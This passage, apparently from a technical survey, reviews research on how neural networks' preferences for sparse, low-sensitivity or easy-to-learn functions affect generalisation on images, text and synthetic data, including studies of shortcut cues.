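Feature learning can even worsen generalisation in that case. In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) trained fully connected networks on three standard image collections, starting from either small or very large weights. Small starting weights let the hidden units adapt to the data, while very large ones keep them almost fixed, so the network behaves like a kernel method. The networks with almost fixed hidden units generalised better on these collections.

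Their explanation concerns a different kind of sparsity, in which few hidden units compute distinct functions. A unit max(t, 0) has a crease where t crosses zero. If the units point in very many directions, their creases blend into a nearly smooth function. Training from small weights gathers the units into a limited number of directions, so the creases remain sharp. When a picture shifts or stretches slightly, all its pixel values change together, and the input can cross several creases. The network's output then changes more than it should, since the picture still shows the same object.

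For random smooth targets on a sphere, a calculation predicts how fast the error falls with the number of examples m. With five input coordinates and a very smooth target, the error falls like m^(−1.75) when the units adapt and m^(−2.5) in the kernel limit, where all the weights move only slightly. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the error by a factor of 56 in the first case and 316 in the second. If the target is rough enough, the two rates are equal. The derivation isn't a complete proof, but simulations agreed with it.

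To test the explanation on images, Petrini and colleagues deformed pictures so that pixels moved by about one position on average. They divided the resulting change in the network's output by the change from random noise of the same size. This ratio was consistently lower for the networks with fixed units. Both versions had the same architecture and data, so the training method must explain the difference in accuracy. The role of smoothness is less certain, because a lower ratio accompanied better accuracy but nobody varied the ratio on its own.

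Adapting the units also made the networks ignore uninformative pixels near the edges of the picture, but on these collections the loss of smoothness outweighed this benefit. In contrast, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, become more stable under deformations as they learn features. Petrini and colleagues say that the reason is still unexplained.

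### Text

In text, too, the relevant words can appear in different positions from one example to the next. The word that reverses a film review's verdict may be the third or the thirtieth. Replacing words one at a time can also produce sentences that nobody would write, and a classifier's output on those sentences is weak evidence about the real task.

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, used a language model to replace phrases with alternatives that fitted the rest of the sentence. The classifier RoBERTa, a pretrained Transformer, then labelled the resulting sentences on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance of the labels across a phrase's replacements measures how much that phrase matters. Block sensitivity is the largest total variance obtainable by dividing the sentence into separate phrases. This is roughly the number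 of phrases that could each change the label alone.

In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", every suggested replacement for "gorgeous" left the review positive, so the variance was zero. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included both "bleak" and "honest", and the variance was 0.58.

Of 15 tasks compared, those that require reasoning, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had the highest block sensitivity. Judging whether a review is positive had low block sensitivity, mostly below three. In simple classification tasks, sensitivity stopped growing once sentences were more than a few words long, but in the harder tasks it kept rising with length.

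These numbers were calculated from a model's labels, so they might have reflected the model's quirks. Hahn and colleagues repeated the calculation with human labels for one sentiment task and one reasoning task, and the reasoning task was still clearly more sensitive. In a separate test, people rewrote sentences to reverse the label, and they found more separate places to do so in the reasoning task. These results indicate that the difference comes from the tasks rather than from the model.

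Sensitivity also predicted which tasks simple models could learn. Its correlation with their improvement over always guessing the most common label was −0.71 for a model that averages word vectors and −0.82 for a bidirectional LSTM. For RoBERTa it was −0.05. RoBERTa has a different architecture from the LSTM and was also pretrained on a vast amount of text, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Hahn and colleagues favour the explanation that pretraining gives the network an internal representation from which a function of low sensitivity can compute the answer.

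Low sensitivity in text doesn't imply dependence on few words. The first review contains three words of praise, so replacing any one leaves two. Its sensitivity is low because the evidence is redundant, as in a majority vote with many voters, where a single vote rarely changes the result.

Even when a prediction rests on a few words, the function as a whole may depend on every word in the input. Suppose ten bits spell out a position among 1,024 other bits, and the output is the bit at that position. Each answer requires only 11 bits, but all 1,034 are relevant because any of the 1,024 could be selected. The average sensitivity is only 6, because flipping the selected bit always changes the output and flipping any one of the ten position bits changes it half the time.

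Much of language is more like this example than like a parity of fixed bits. To resolve a pronoun, a reader has to find the right noun, wherever it is. The sample-size theorems for k-sparse functions assume one fixed set of coordinates, so they don't directly apply. Theorems on attention in which the input determines the relevant positions are a better match, and the groups of rows in *xRFM* are a simple version of the same idea for tables.

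### Low sensitivity in trained Transformers

On synthetic bits, Transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, tested for the same tendency on images and text. They added random noise to one image patch or one word's vector at a time and checked whether the predicted label changed. They defined sensitivity as the share of positions where the noise changed the prediction, averaged over the training examples.

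| Data | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.083 to 0.367 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 0.010 | 0.045 to 0.056 |
| ImageNet, large pretrained networks | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| MRPC, pairs of sentences | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| QQP, pairs of questions | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

The strength of the noise varies between rows, so only values within a row are comparable. On CIFAR-10, all the networks used the same type of optimiser and reached similar training accuracy. One of them, ConvMixer, divides images into patches as the Transformers do, but uses convolutions instead of attention. Its sensitivity was 0.083, so using patches doesn't explain the Transformers' low values. The cause could be attention or other differences between the designs.

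The size of the gap depends on the measure. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread the noise over the whole input instead of one patch, the networks differed less. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has notable drawbacks as a measure of simplicity, and proposes measuring how well the output withstands noise in all coordinates at once.

Training can also change a network's sensitivity without changing its architecture. Adding noise to the training pictures, or penalising changes in the output when a patch changed, made a Transformer less sensitive. It also became more accurate on corrupted pictures, especially blurred and noisy ones. Low sensitivity is therefore useful whether it comes from the architecture or from training.

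To separate low sensitivity from sparsity, Vasudeva and colleagues built artificial sentences with two sources of evidence: a single special word that always revealed the label, and a majority vote among many common words. In the first dataset, the special word appeared three times per sentence and the vote was three to two. Changing one word could reverse the vote but not remove every copy of the special word, and a one-layer attention model learned to rely on the special word. In the second dataset, the special word appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5, and the model relied on the vote.

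The model thus learned the less sensitive rule even when a sparser one was available. But signal strength could also explain this result. Three copies of the special word give a stronger average signal than a three-to-two vote, and a 12-to-5 vote gives a stronger signal than a single special word. Gradient descent would learn the stronger signal first, with or without a preference for low sensitivity.

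Low sensitivity and sparsity can conflict in theory. The function that returns the first bit is as sparse as a non-constant function can be, but flipping that bit changes the answer on every input. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that on long enough inputs, a Transformer with random weights almost surely has some input where no single flip changes the output. The theory therefore predicts that Transformers effectively can't learn the first-bit function. They do learn it in experiments at practical lengths, so this kind of theorem is a poor guide to which sparse functions are learnable in practice.

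### Easy cues

A preference for simple functions is a drawback when the simplest pattern in the training data isn't the intended one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues repeated a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues in which each picture joins a photograph to a handwritten digit, and both indicate the class. The network classified the pictures mostly by the digit.

The theory of gradient descent suggests why. Suppose the label is a parity of three bits, and a separate single bit agrees with the label 90% of the time. The network learns the single bit first, because it correlates with the label on its own. With squared error, the best prediction from that bit is 0.8 times its value, which leaves less error to be reduced by learning the parity. Detecting the parity then takes about 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.8, times as many examples as it would without the single bit. If the single bit agrees with the label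 99% of the time, the factor is 25. If it always agrees, no error remains to make the network learn the parity.

A cue that occupies few pixels isn't necessarily learned early. In another test, Radhakrishnan and colleagues marked pictures of aeroplanes and trucks with a small star whose colour indicated the class. A network trained on only 553 pictures, 500 of them aeroplanes, fitted nearly all the training labels while its test accuracy was still about 80%. It learned to use the star only after much longer training, and test accuracy then rose to 99.4%.

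In the digit and star tests, the easy cue predicts the label at least as well as the hard one, so relying on it does not reduce accuracy on data of the same kind. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues (2024) instead used synthetic data in which one cue was easier to extract and the other predicted the label more reliably. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of non-linear units made networks rely too much on the easier cue. Because the data were the same, this bias must come from the network and its training.

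Conclusions from natural photographs are rarely this clear. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick, and it was right on 90.8% of new photographs. When they replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points. The network evidently relied largely on the eyes, perhaps because people who wear lipstick often wear eye make-up too.

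The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the replaced part of the eye region was the part that affected the output most, according to the average gradient outer product. The test also can't show why the network relied more on the eyes than on the lips. Eye make-up may be easier to detect in a small photograph, or it may predict the labels in this collection almost as well as the lips do.
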